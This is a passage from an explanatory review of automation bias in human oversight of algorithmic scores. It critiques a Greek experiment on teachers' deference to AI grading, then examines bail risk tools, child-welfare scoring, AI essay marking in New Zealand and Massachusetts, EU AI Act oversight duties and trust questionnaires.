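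Adjustment is legitimate, because random assignment always leaves some chance differences between groups. But in an experiment of this size one would expect it to make the estimate more precise without moving it much, and here the estimate grew by half. The interval around 0.300 corresponds to an increase of between 8% and 36%, so 14% is well inside it. With the AI label, a pupil with good work received between 0.2 and 0.3 fewer points out of ten. That would hardly matter in one exercise, but it might over a whole year of marks that are all slightly too low.

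The effect remained in robustness checks where Goulas and colleagues used the signed difference instead of the absolute one, dropped marks on the far side of the fair mark (above 8 or below 2), or moved the fair mark up or down by a point. These checks rule out a few extreme marks as the cause of the result, but they are less independent than they look. For a teacher who gives 6 to work worth 8, the signed version only turns a 2 into a −2, and moving the fair mark to 9 adds a point to the gap whichever label the teacher saw. The difference between labels could hardly change much unless many teachers had overshot the fair mark.

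### Deference or stricter marking

Goulas and colleagues interpret their results as selective deference, in which teachers accept an AI's harsh grading but not its lenient grading. But the AI label may instead have led teachers to give lower marks in both scenarios. Most teachers in the harsh scenario gave marks below the deserved 8, so a bigger gap means a lower mark. Most in the lenient scenario gave marks above the deserved 2, so a smaller gap also means a lower mark. Teachers who saw the label therefore gave marks about 0.30 points lower when the work deserved 8 and about 0.11 points lower when it deserved 2.

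Deference to the AI would have pulled marks towards 5 from both sides, so marks in the lenient scenario should have been higher under the AI label than under the colleague's, but they were slightly lower. The estimates are lower under the AI label in both scenarios, as would be expected if teachers simply mark more strictly after seeing an AI's mark. The reason is unclear, but perhaps teachers want to compensate a pupil for a colleague's harshness and not for a machine's.

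The lenient estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between the two readings. Its interval, from −0.627 to 0.412, is more than two and a half times as wide as the harsh one. It includes both deference as strong as in the harsh scenario and an equally large drop in marks. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under the two labels, but an estimate this imprecise is not evidence that the labels made no difference.

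They also pooled the two scenarios and found that the label's effect on the gap differed significantly between them. Based on the published estimates, this finding looks less secure than the harsh result. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 0.41, with an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The pooled model may be more precise, for instance because teachers in both scenarios came from the same counties. But even a real difference would not establish selective deference, because a uniform drop in marks widens the gap in one scenario and narrows it in the other.

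Goulas and Megalokonomou registered the experiment before it began (*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, 2024). They planned for 600 teachers in two groups, with the first grade coming from a human in one group and an AI in the other. Their main measure was how close the teachers' grades came to the first grade. The public part of the registration doesn't mention the harsh and lenient scenarios or the fairness gap, but the part that isn't public may cover them.

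On the registered measure, however, there is no clear sign that teachers followed the AI more than the colleague across both kinds of error. If most marks lay between the 5 and the fair mark, a wider fairness gap means a mark closer to the 5. On that assumption, the AI label moved marks 0.30 points closer to the suggested 5 in the harsh scenario and 0.11 points away from it in the lenient one. The average is about 0.1 points closer, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4.

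The result for harsh grades still holds, because Goulas and colleagues randomised the label and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A pupil with good work loses marks whichever interpretation is right. But the result is weaker evidence of a general trust in machines than the headline figure suggests.

### Which teachers the label affected

In the harsh scenario, the label made a clear difference for some groups of teachers:

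| Group | Adjusted difference in fairness gap (AI minus colleague) |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 |
| High technological literacy (self-rated) | 0.486 |
| Under 51 | 0.463 |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 |

The difference was small and could be due to chance for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. It was 0.394 for men and 0.260 for women, but the gap between men and women was not reliable. In the lenient scenario, the label made no significant difference in any group.

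In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account by her university, Megalokonomou concluded from this that the teachers most eager to bring AI into schools may be the worst at catching its mistakes. The evidence for that is thin, because an effect that is significant among younger teachers but not among older ones does not establish that the groups differ. If the groups were about the same size, the older teachers' effect would have to be around 0.14, smaller but not zero, to produce the overall 0.30. Goulas and colleagues tested the differences between groups and advise caution because some of the intervals, including those for age, overlap.

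They also examined at least nine characteristics, so one or two differences are likely to appear by chance. The "low" technology group also needs careful interpretation. The median teacher rated their own technological literacy at 4 out of 5, so many in that group must have thought themselves quite capable.

If the differences between groups are real, the average effect depends on who was in the sample. About 8% of the teachers held a doctorate, compared with roughly 2% of Greek schoolteachers, which would inflate the effect. But their average age was 49, compared with 40 for the profession, which would shrink it.

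### Whether teachers thought the AI more able

After entering their own mark, teachers rated whoever had set the 5 on five qualities: ability, comprehension, fairness, good intent and responsibility. The scale ran from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used the ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate factor and a part that does not. For ability, the part that runs through the factor is a product:

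indirect effect = (label's effect on perceived ability) × (perceived ability's effect on the fairness gap)

In the harsh scenario, the indirect effect was 0.218 through ability (95% interval 0.106 to 0.329) and 0.143 through responsibility (0.026 to 0.260). The effects through the other three mediators were close to zero. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let the low mark stand because the AI label made the grader seem more competent.

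But they also report that teachers rated the AI *lower* than the colleague on ability, in both scenarios. That makes the first term of the product negative. The product can then be positive only if the second term is negative too, which means that teachers who thought more highly of the grader ended up closer to the fair mark. The ratings and the 0.218 can both be correct, but the explanation cannot be correct as well. (Statistical adjustment could in principle reverse the first sign, but that would be very odd in a randomised comparison.)

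The lenient scenario has no such conflict. Teachers again rated the AI lower, and higher ratings went with a wider gap, so the indirect effect through ability was negative (−0.285). In both scenarios, teachers who thought better of the grader gave the pupil a higher mark, whether that moved the mark closer to 8 or further from 2.

A rough calculation supports this. In the lenient scenario, teachers rated the colleague's ability around 2 points above the AI's, and the average over both labels was 1.03. If the two groups were the same size, the AI was rated about 0 and the colleague about 2. Goulas and colleagues say that teachers' ratings of the AI did not change between scenarios, so the average of 0.67 in the harsh scenario means the colleague must have been rated about 1.3. Dividing the indirect effects by these differences in rating gives roughly 0.15 extra marks for the pupil per extra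 point of perceived ability in both scenarios.

That pattern more likely arises because some people rate both the pupil and the grader generously. Deference explains it poorly, because a teacher impressed by the grader should stay near 5 in both scenarios, which would mean a lower mark in the harsh one. Goulas and colleagues adjusted for generosity, but they measured it with a single sample exercise, which cannot capture all of it.

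The same arithmetic casts doubt on whether harshness made the AI look competent. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that teachers read an AI's strictness as competence. But if teachers rated the AI the same in both scenarios, the gap in perceived ability between AI and colleague shrank in the harsh scenario only because they thought less of a harsh colleague. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) repeats the claim that teachers saw the harsh algorithm as highly able, a few paragraphs after quoting Megalokonomou as saying that they rated it less competent than a colleague.

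Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the label's effect to ability and 47% to responsibility. As Silicon Canals points out, these shares add up to more than 100% because the paths overlap and Goulas and colleagues analyse them one at a time. The shares are also too high, because they are calculated by dividing by 0.30, while the indirect and direct effects add up to about 0.34 in each of the five analyses. They should be 64% and 42%.

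Teachers' ratings of the five qualities were also so closely correlated that it is hard to treat them as five separate reasons. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to a set of questions agree, was about 0.90 both for all five together and for fairness and responsibility alone. The value for those two implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between them. Teachers may have had one overall impression of the grader.

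Goulas and colleagues describe the mediation results as suggestive and not fully causal, because they collected the ratings after teachers had seen who set the 5. They also asked for the ratings after the marking, so that the questions could not influence the marks, but this means the mark may have shaped the rating. A teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to think well of whoever set it. To find out whether perceived competence matters, researchers would have to vary it, for example by telling some teachers that the grader has a good record and others that it has a poor one, which Goulas and colleagues recommend as a next step.

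### What teachers said about AI

At the end of the questionnaire, teachers answered general questions about AI on the same scale from −5 to +5. Their average agreement that AI can grade fairly was 0.03. Their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of whether this is ethically acceptable averaged −1.33. Yet 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them.

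Some teachers explained their doubts in a comment box. One asked whether an AI could take account of a pupil's absence through illness. Another described the difficulty of marking a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. Three quarters of the comments that raised reservations concerned moral or personal circumstances like these, and the rest concerned technical limits.

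Megalokonomou told Dolan that the biggest surprise was the gap between what teachers said and what they did: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The contrast holds on average. Teachers on the whole did not want AI to grade, but in the harsh scenario they ended up closer to a mark from AI than to the same mark from a colleague.

The averages cannot show that the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. The mean answer to the fairness question was near zero, but the standard deviation was 2.81, so many teachers were fairly sure that AI grades fairly and many were fairly sure it doesn't. The teachers who left the low mark in place may have been the ones who liked AI.

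Half of the teachers had also just seen a mark that was three points off and had an AI label, which may have lowered their opinion of AI grading before they were asked for it. If the label made teachers stricter instead of more deferential, there is less of a contradiction to explain, because someone can think poorly of AI grading and still give a lower mark after seeing an AI label.

The teachers who took part may also have been unusually familiar with AI. In an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, Sofoklis Goulas reported that around 13% of Greek teachers used generative AI at least weekly for lesson preparation and that nearly half never did. Those figures may come from a different survey or an earlier date. If they describe Greek teachers in general, though, teachers who already used AI were much more likely than others to answer this questionnaire.

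### What the follow-up trials can add

The checklist made the correct mark easy to find, which limits what the experiment can show about everyday marking. Goulas and colleagues say that the experiment measures reluctance to overrule a source, not how well teachers catch errors when the right mark is uncertain. Ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness might make teachers rely more on the AI, or might make them trust their own reading of the script. Each teacher also encountered the AI only once, without an explanation or a record of its accuracy. Because the experiment tested only one suggested mark and one size of error, it doesn't show how teachers would respond to a one-point error or to an error close to a pass mark.

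Members of the same team have registered two further trials. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 schoolteachers, who would each mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, the software would randomly provide no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with some context from the marking scheme and a one-sentence reason. The AI's accuracy would vary on some pieces, so the trial could measure separately how often teachers reject right suggestions and accept wrong ones. Marks given without AI input would show how far teachers' own marks are from the fair mark, which would help separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement about what the work deserves.

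*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant trained to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial would also vary the name on the script, to test whether teachers mark identical work differently depending on who seems to have written it, and whether the AI reduces or magnifies the difference. No assistant is trained to be lenient, so the trial will not test whether teachers resist lenient guidance.

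Both trials were due to finish by July 2026, but neither has published results. They may show how much an AI's suggestion influences a teacher. Neither includes a colleague's mark, though, so the 2026 experiment would still be needed to judge whether the same suggestion influences a teacher more when it comes from an AI than from a colleague.

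## Studies of scoring systems in official use

The pupil in the study of Greek teachers was fictional, so leaving a bad mark alone harmed no one. In official use, scores help judges decide who waits for trial in jail and help child-protection workers decide which families to investigate. Courts and agencies keep records, so researchers can compare thousands of scores with the decisions that followed. The officials in these records often rejected the advice, but it is harder to determine whether they were right to do so.

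### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and whether they must put up money first. In Kentucky, judges did this in a few minutes over the phone, after a court officer described the case. The officer used a points checklist to estimate the risk that the defendant would miss court or reoffend, and could choose to tell the judge whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a law required officers to report the risk level and recommended that judges not demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones.

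Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The data cover about 131,000 cases between 2011 and 2013. Before the law, judges set bail without money for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until officers had to mention it, though Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

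On these figures, however, judges still required money bail from more than half of the defendants for whom the law advised against it. Judges could override the advice with only a few words of explanation, such as "flight risk".

Most judges knew the risk level before the law changed, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame, because a judge who followed it could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. The data also fit another explanation. Judges could learn from the recommendation how much risk the legislature wanted them to accept, and a judge who respected the legislature's wishes would have acted the same way even without fearing blame.

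It is also debatable whether these judges were deferring to a machine. The checklist supplied the points, but legislators chose the cut-off, and 90% of defendants fell below it. Advice can also have this effect without a computer. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that when someone miscalculated the recommended sentence under ordinary sentencing guidelines, the mistake changed the sentence imposed.

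### Whether judges improved on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to detain or release the defendant. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

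A judge may depart from an algorithm because they prefer a different release rate, regardless of how well they predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done either, the judge's choices led to four extra cases of misconduct.

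The 12 in this example is hard to determine, because the judge will have jailed some of those 80 defendants, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. By tracing how misconduct changed with the share released, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about the people in jail, the same records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

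An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendations, while the other 10% did better. On average, judges' departures raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges chose no better than chance.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

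Most of these judges would have made fewer mistakes by deferring more, so underreliance caused more errors than overreliance. Requiring them all to follow the algorithm would have helped on average, but it would have prevented the departures that did some good. The comparison also cannot show how many of the algorithm's errors a more careful judge would have caught, since all of the judges may have missed the same ones.

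Angelova and colleagues could score the judges because the law gave them a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing has several aims, and a departure from a risk score may serve one of the others. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed from the advice in systematic ways, and the reform led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In their 2019 working paper on the same reform, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency counts as an error if the score is the standard, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and many people would say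 the judges were doing their job. The Greek teachers who worried about a pupil's illness or home life had a similar objection to AI marks.

Public scrutiny can also change how closely judges follow a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This resembles the way auditors relied on a decision aid when they feared a lawsuit. However, judges who worry about headlines have a reason to detain more people whatever the algorithm recommends, so the change may have come more from a wish to be harsh than from deference to the algorithm.

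### A fault that displayed wrong scores

In laboratory studies, researchers deliberately add errors to an automated aid's advice. Doing this with real reports of child abuse would be unethical, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault introduced such errors.

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to screen each report in for investigation or screen it out. A tool scores every child in the report for the risk of another report and the risk of removal from home, and the worker sees the highest score. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

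For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, including families' previous contact with child-welfare services, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers used their experience and other information to screen in reports the tool had scored too low.

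This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in a job with real consequences. Workers could look up the families' correct histories in the county's records, and doing so was part of handling a call. The students in Skitka's simulator also had correct information in front of them, but checking it took their attention away from flying. If this explains the difference, it supports the attention account of automation bias, and having to read the evidence anyway protects people. A teacher who reads every script is in the call workers' position, unlike one who opens only the scripts with odd-looking marks.

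However, the correct score is only a prediction. The study shows that workers followed the tool less when it departed from its own formula, but it does not show that they protected more children. It also provides little evidence about mistakes in the formula itself, since no record would have contradicted those.

### Marking writing tests in New Zealand

Pupils in New Zealand must meet literacy and numeracy requirements to gain the NCEA, the country's main school qualification. Since May 2025 the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used software to score all writing tests that pupils submit digitally. People also mark some of the scripts, and NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* specifies that the human result overrides the software's if they differ. The software and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025, according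 to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

According to the Otago Daily Times, a paper for the secondary teachers' union conference quoted NZQA as putting agreement with human markers at "80+%" and gave the number of people checking the tests as 100 in 2024 and 34 in 2026. NZQA's own account of the May 2025 round mentions 43 markers.

The agreement figure depends heavily on how agreement is defined. The table combines NZQA's figures with those in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), an independent evaluation that NZQA commissioned.

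| What has to match | Round | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved or not achieved | Pilot | About 80% |
| Each of four criteria, scored 0 to 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% |
| Each of four criteria, scored 0 to 4 | First round of 2026 | 79.6% |
| Total out of 16, exactly | First round of 2026 | 40.1% |
| Total out of 16, within one point | First round of 2026 | 84.5% |

NZQA reported that human markers agreed with one another on achievement 87% of the time in one check and 75% in another. The software agreed with human markers 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

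The 2026 figures come from the roughly 30% of scripts that NZQA chose for human marking. Roughly 10,000 were near the pass mark, about 5,500 carried a warning from the software (usually for a low-confidence score), and up to 1,000 had very low or very high scores. Choosing scripts this way is a sensible use of markers' time, but it leaves the software's performance on the other 70% unmeasured. Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts.

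The markers did not see the software's score, so they could not defer to it, which makes the agreement figures meaningful. Blind marking is the strictest form of the laboratory remedy of having people judge before they see the advice, but it is expensive. Because agreement was high, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA consider marking fewer scripts near the pass mark, or having people review the software's scores on those scripts instead of marking them blind. NZQA is considering how to act on the recommendations.

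Replacing blind marking with review would save time, but it would remove the protection from the scripts where an error is most likely to change a pupil's result. Agreement would probably rise even if the software got no better, because reviewers would start from its score. NZQA also retrains the software on human marks, so any mistakes that reviewers let stand would enter the training data as human judgements, and the next version would be trained to repeat them. The software already marks slightly lower than people do, by 0.07 of a point on average. The difference is tiny, but the Greek teachers were slower to correct an AI when it marked too low. Keeping blind marking with a smaller sample seems better than switching to review.

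Jisc, a British organisation that supports technology in universities and colleges, has been running a trial of AI marking tools. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported that the tools may not save academics any time in the long run if academics stay in control of the marking.

### Essay scores in Massachusetts and a detector in Australia

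Massachusetts uses AI to score essays in its state tests, the MCAS. In 2025 about 1,400 essays received wrong scores, according to the television station NBC10 Boston. People were already giving a tenth of the AI-scored essays a second reading, but the wrong scores still reached school districts in the preliminary results.

A teacher in Lowell noticed that some of the scores made no sense while reading her third-grade pupils' essays over the summer. She told her principal, who told the district. An assistant superintendent then read about 1,000 essays and found one scored zero that deserved six points out of seven. The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem, and its contractor rescored the essays.

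The teacher caught the error because she read the essays and knew the children who had written them, though nobody had asked her to check the AI. A zero in place of a six is also easy to notice, whereas a fault that took one point off every essay might have gone unnoticed through the summer. Districts had a period in which to dispute the preliminary results, but this helps only if someone checks the scores.

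AI detectors, which estimate the likelihood that a machine wrote a text, put staff in a harder position because the text itself rarely shows whether one did. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. Staff had used Turnitin's detector, and some students had to hand over notes and browsing histories to prove they had done their own work. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigation and stopped using the detector in March 2025.

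Some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to get the process over with, and some guilty ones may have escaped because nobody could prove the case, so the figure of a quarter is not the detector's error rate. It also does not separate staff who treated the detector's score as proof from staff who used it to support their own suspicions.

### What an override rate can hide

Institutions often count how many automated scores their staff change, but a low count does not by itself show automation bias, because it also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose teachers review 1,000 AI marks and change 20 of them, all correctly, for an override rate of 2%. If the AI was wrong on 25 scripts, the teachers caught 80% of its errors, but if it was wrong on 200, they caught 10%.

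A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The judges who released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining were clearly not deferring to it automatically, but most of them would have done better if they had followed it more.

Appeals and complaints do not fill the gap, because people make them only when they notice a problem and think it worth pursuing. A pupil who expected a poor mark will not query one that is too low, and almost nobody queries one that is too high. In the records, an unchallenged error looks the same as a correct score.

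To tell whether reviewers leave scores unchanged because the system is good or because they are inattentive, an institution has to re-mark a random sample of scripts blind, including scripts whose scores nobody changed. For an essay, the second mark is still another marker's opinion, but it can show how often reviewers leave a score that a fresh reader would have changed. This is about as close to a measure of overreliance as real marking allows. To find out whether labelling a score as a machine's causes the overreliance, the institution would also have to put some human marks through the same review, which none of the studies in this section did.

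### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, which would include schools, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

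The Act classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including AI graders, as high-risk. Its recitals describe an exception for software that compares marks a teacher has already given with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. The law therefore treats such software more lightly than software that proposes marks for a teacher to check. This fits the evidence reasonably well, since teachers using the exempt software judge the work before seeing any advice.

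Awareness of the bias is a modest requirement, and learning about it only partly protected Skitka's students. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do catch. A school could apparently satisfy its wording by giving a trained teacher full authority to change the AI's marks, even if the teacher never changed any.

The high-risk duties for systems such as AI graders were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

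## What trust questionnaires measure and whether they predict deference

A school that wants to know whether its teachers defer to an AI grader could re-mark a random sample of scripts, but asking the teachers how much they trust the software would take far less work. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The answers can serve as evidence of deference only if the questions measure trust and people who report more trust also follow more advice.

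### From statements to a score

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, before today's AI, to measure trust in automated systems in general. They found groups of words that people link to trust in machines and drew 12 statements from them. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

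A researcher gets a single trust score by subtracting each answer to an unfavourable statement from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averaging all 12 answers. Psychologists call the statements items and the whole set a scale. They use several items because each answer depends partly on accidents, such as how a person understands "reliable", which partly cancel out in an average.

Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI*, describe each step in building a newer scale, for distance-learning students at Anadolu University in Turkey. They began with 47 statements and asked 13 experts to judge them. For each one they calculated a content validity ratio:

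content validity ratio = (experts who approve − half the panel) / half the panel

A statement needed at least ten approvals out of 13 to reach the cut-off of 0.54, calculated as (10 − 6.5) / 6.5. Thirty statements passed. Thirteen students tried out the wording, and then 412 others answered the questionnaire. Üstün and colleagues looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, found five, and checked the result on another 307 students. The final scale has 21 items.

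One statement the experts rejected was "I am familiar with AI", which came from the 2000 scale. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found evidence that the experts were right. Answers to the familiarity item correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the scale, whereas answers to "I am confident in the system" correlated at 0.83 to 0.93. The lower correlation is unsurprising, because someone can know a system well and distrust it for that reason.

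This kind of pruning can also change what a scale measures. Üstün and colleagues' original list included 11 critical statements about barriers, risks and ethics, such as "AI can be misleading", but only one, about data privacy, reached the final version. The experts rejected some, and others failed the later statistical checks, which favour items that people answer in line with the rest. Answers to the remaining items are very consistent with one another, but a student with specific doubts about AI has few places to record them.

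### Consistent answers can hide two attitudes

Researchers usually report a scale's internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between pairs of items is *r*, then, for items with equal spread,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Cronbach's alpha values above 0.8 count as good. Alpha rises with both the number of items and how strongly they correlate. Three items that correlate at 0.3 have an alpha of 0.56, and 12 items with the same correlation have an alpha of 0.84. A high alpha therefore shows that the average of the items is fairly stable, not that every item measures the same thing.

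Factor analysis addresses that question. A researcher proposes that one or more unseen attitudes produce the answers, works out how the items should correlate if so, and compares this with how they actually correlate. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust because the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96) in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this view in a preregistered experiment.

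In one study, 1,485 adults in the United States each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants completed the 12-item scale.

A model with one attitude fitted the answers poorly, and a model with separate trust and distrust fitted much better. One common index of fit, which should be at least 0.95, rose from 0.887 to 0.952. Another, which should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, still short of the standard. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Correcting for random error in the answers, which weakens correlations, brings the figure only to about −0.77.

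Trust and distrust also correlated differently with emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were opposites, each pair of correlations would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

The wording may explain some of this. All the distrust items are unfavourable and all the trust items are favourable, and people sometimes misread or skim unfavourable statements. Their answers to those statements would then resemble one another even if trust and distrust were a single attitude. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Including favourably worded distrust items, such as "I have no worries about this system", would help to separate the two explanations.

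Scharowski and colleagues say that researchers should never combine the 12 items into one score. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, think a single score is acceptable because the whole scale is so consistent. But a scale can be consistent without measuring a single attitude. From the figures that Scharowski and colleagues report, the 12 items together would have an alpha of about 0.94, even though the one-attitude model fitted the same data badly.

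Combining trust and distrust into one score also loses information that matters in a school. Suppose a teacher has used an AI grader for a year, relies on it for arithmetic and has found mistakes in its essay grading. This teacher answers 5 to every trust item and 5 to every distrust item, for a combined score of 4.17. A colleague who has barely used the grader answers 3 to every trust item and 2 to every distrust item, for a combined score of 4.25. The scores are almost identical, even though only the first teacher has used the grader enough to know where to be careful.

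### Three items and a stated intention

A scale also needs evidence of validity, that is, evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure. One check is whether scores change when they should, as they did in the video experiment. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when its answers were right and 2.00 when they were wrong, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81, respectively. This test is fairly easy to pass, since almost any question about the chatbot would have drawn different answers for the two videos.

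McGrath and colleagues also asked people what they would do. In their first two studies, 540 Americans read short descriptions of an AI system, such as an assistant on a website that compares phone plans. Depending on the version, the assistant had previously recommended a good plan, recommended one with poor reception, or put companies that paid for placement at the top of its list. Participants completed the 12-item scale and then rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation".

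Trust scores predicted these intentions better than age, education, gender or a general tendency to trust people or machines did. But 12 items are too many to ask repeatedly while somebody is working. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a short form from three of the strongest items:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

They tested the short form in two more studies with 362 people, about half of whom answered it and half the full scale. Other measures, including whether the assistant had performed well or badly, explained 63% of the variation in people's intentions in one study and 51% in the other. Adding the short trust score raised these figures to 85% and 88%.

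These figures are high partly because the questions are similar. Participants make nearly the same judgement when they rate "I can trust the AI assistant" and "I would follow the system's recommendation". They rate both within a few minutes, about the same imaginary assistant, and people who like to appear consistent will give matching answers. McGrath and colleagues also chose the three items partly because they had correlated well with intentions in the first two studies. The later studies used new participants, so the result is not circular, but the selection was designed to produce correlations like these.

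The short form's alpha was 0.97, which implies that its three items correlate at about 0.92, so answering them is almost like answering one question three times. That makes the form convenient for tracking changes in trust, but it has no distrust items and so cannot distinguish a wary user from an uninformed one. McGrath and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the scale against people's behavior, since people do not always act on their intentions.

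A high score also does not show that someone prefers machines to people, because none of the items mentions a human adviser. In most of McGrath and colleagues' comparisons, people's general tendency to trust others had little relation to their trust in the AI, while their tendency to trust machines was more often related to it. A teacher's trust in an AI grader is therefore a poor guide to how much the same teacher trusts a colleague.

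### Scales for students and teachers

Several teams have made trust scales for education. In *The critical role of trust in adopting AI-powered educational technology for learning*, Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain, Swamy and their co-authors (2025) developed one from the answers of 665 university students on eight courses. It has 21 items in four groups, covering how useful AI seems to students, what obstacles they see, how ready they feel to use it, and whether they intend to trust it.

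Nazaretsky and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which trust makes educational AI seem more useful to students, both directly and by making them feel more ready to use it. The model cannot establish that direction because the same questionnaire measured both trust and usefulness. Students may trust AI because they have found it useful.

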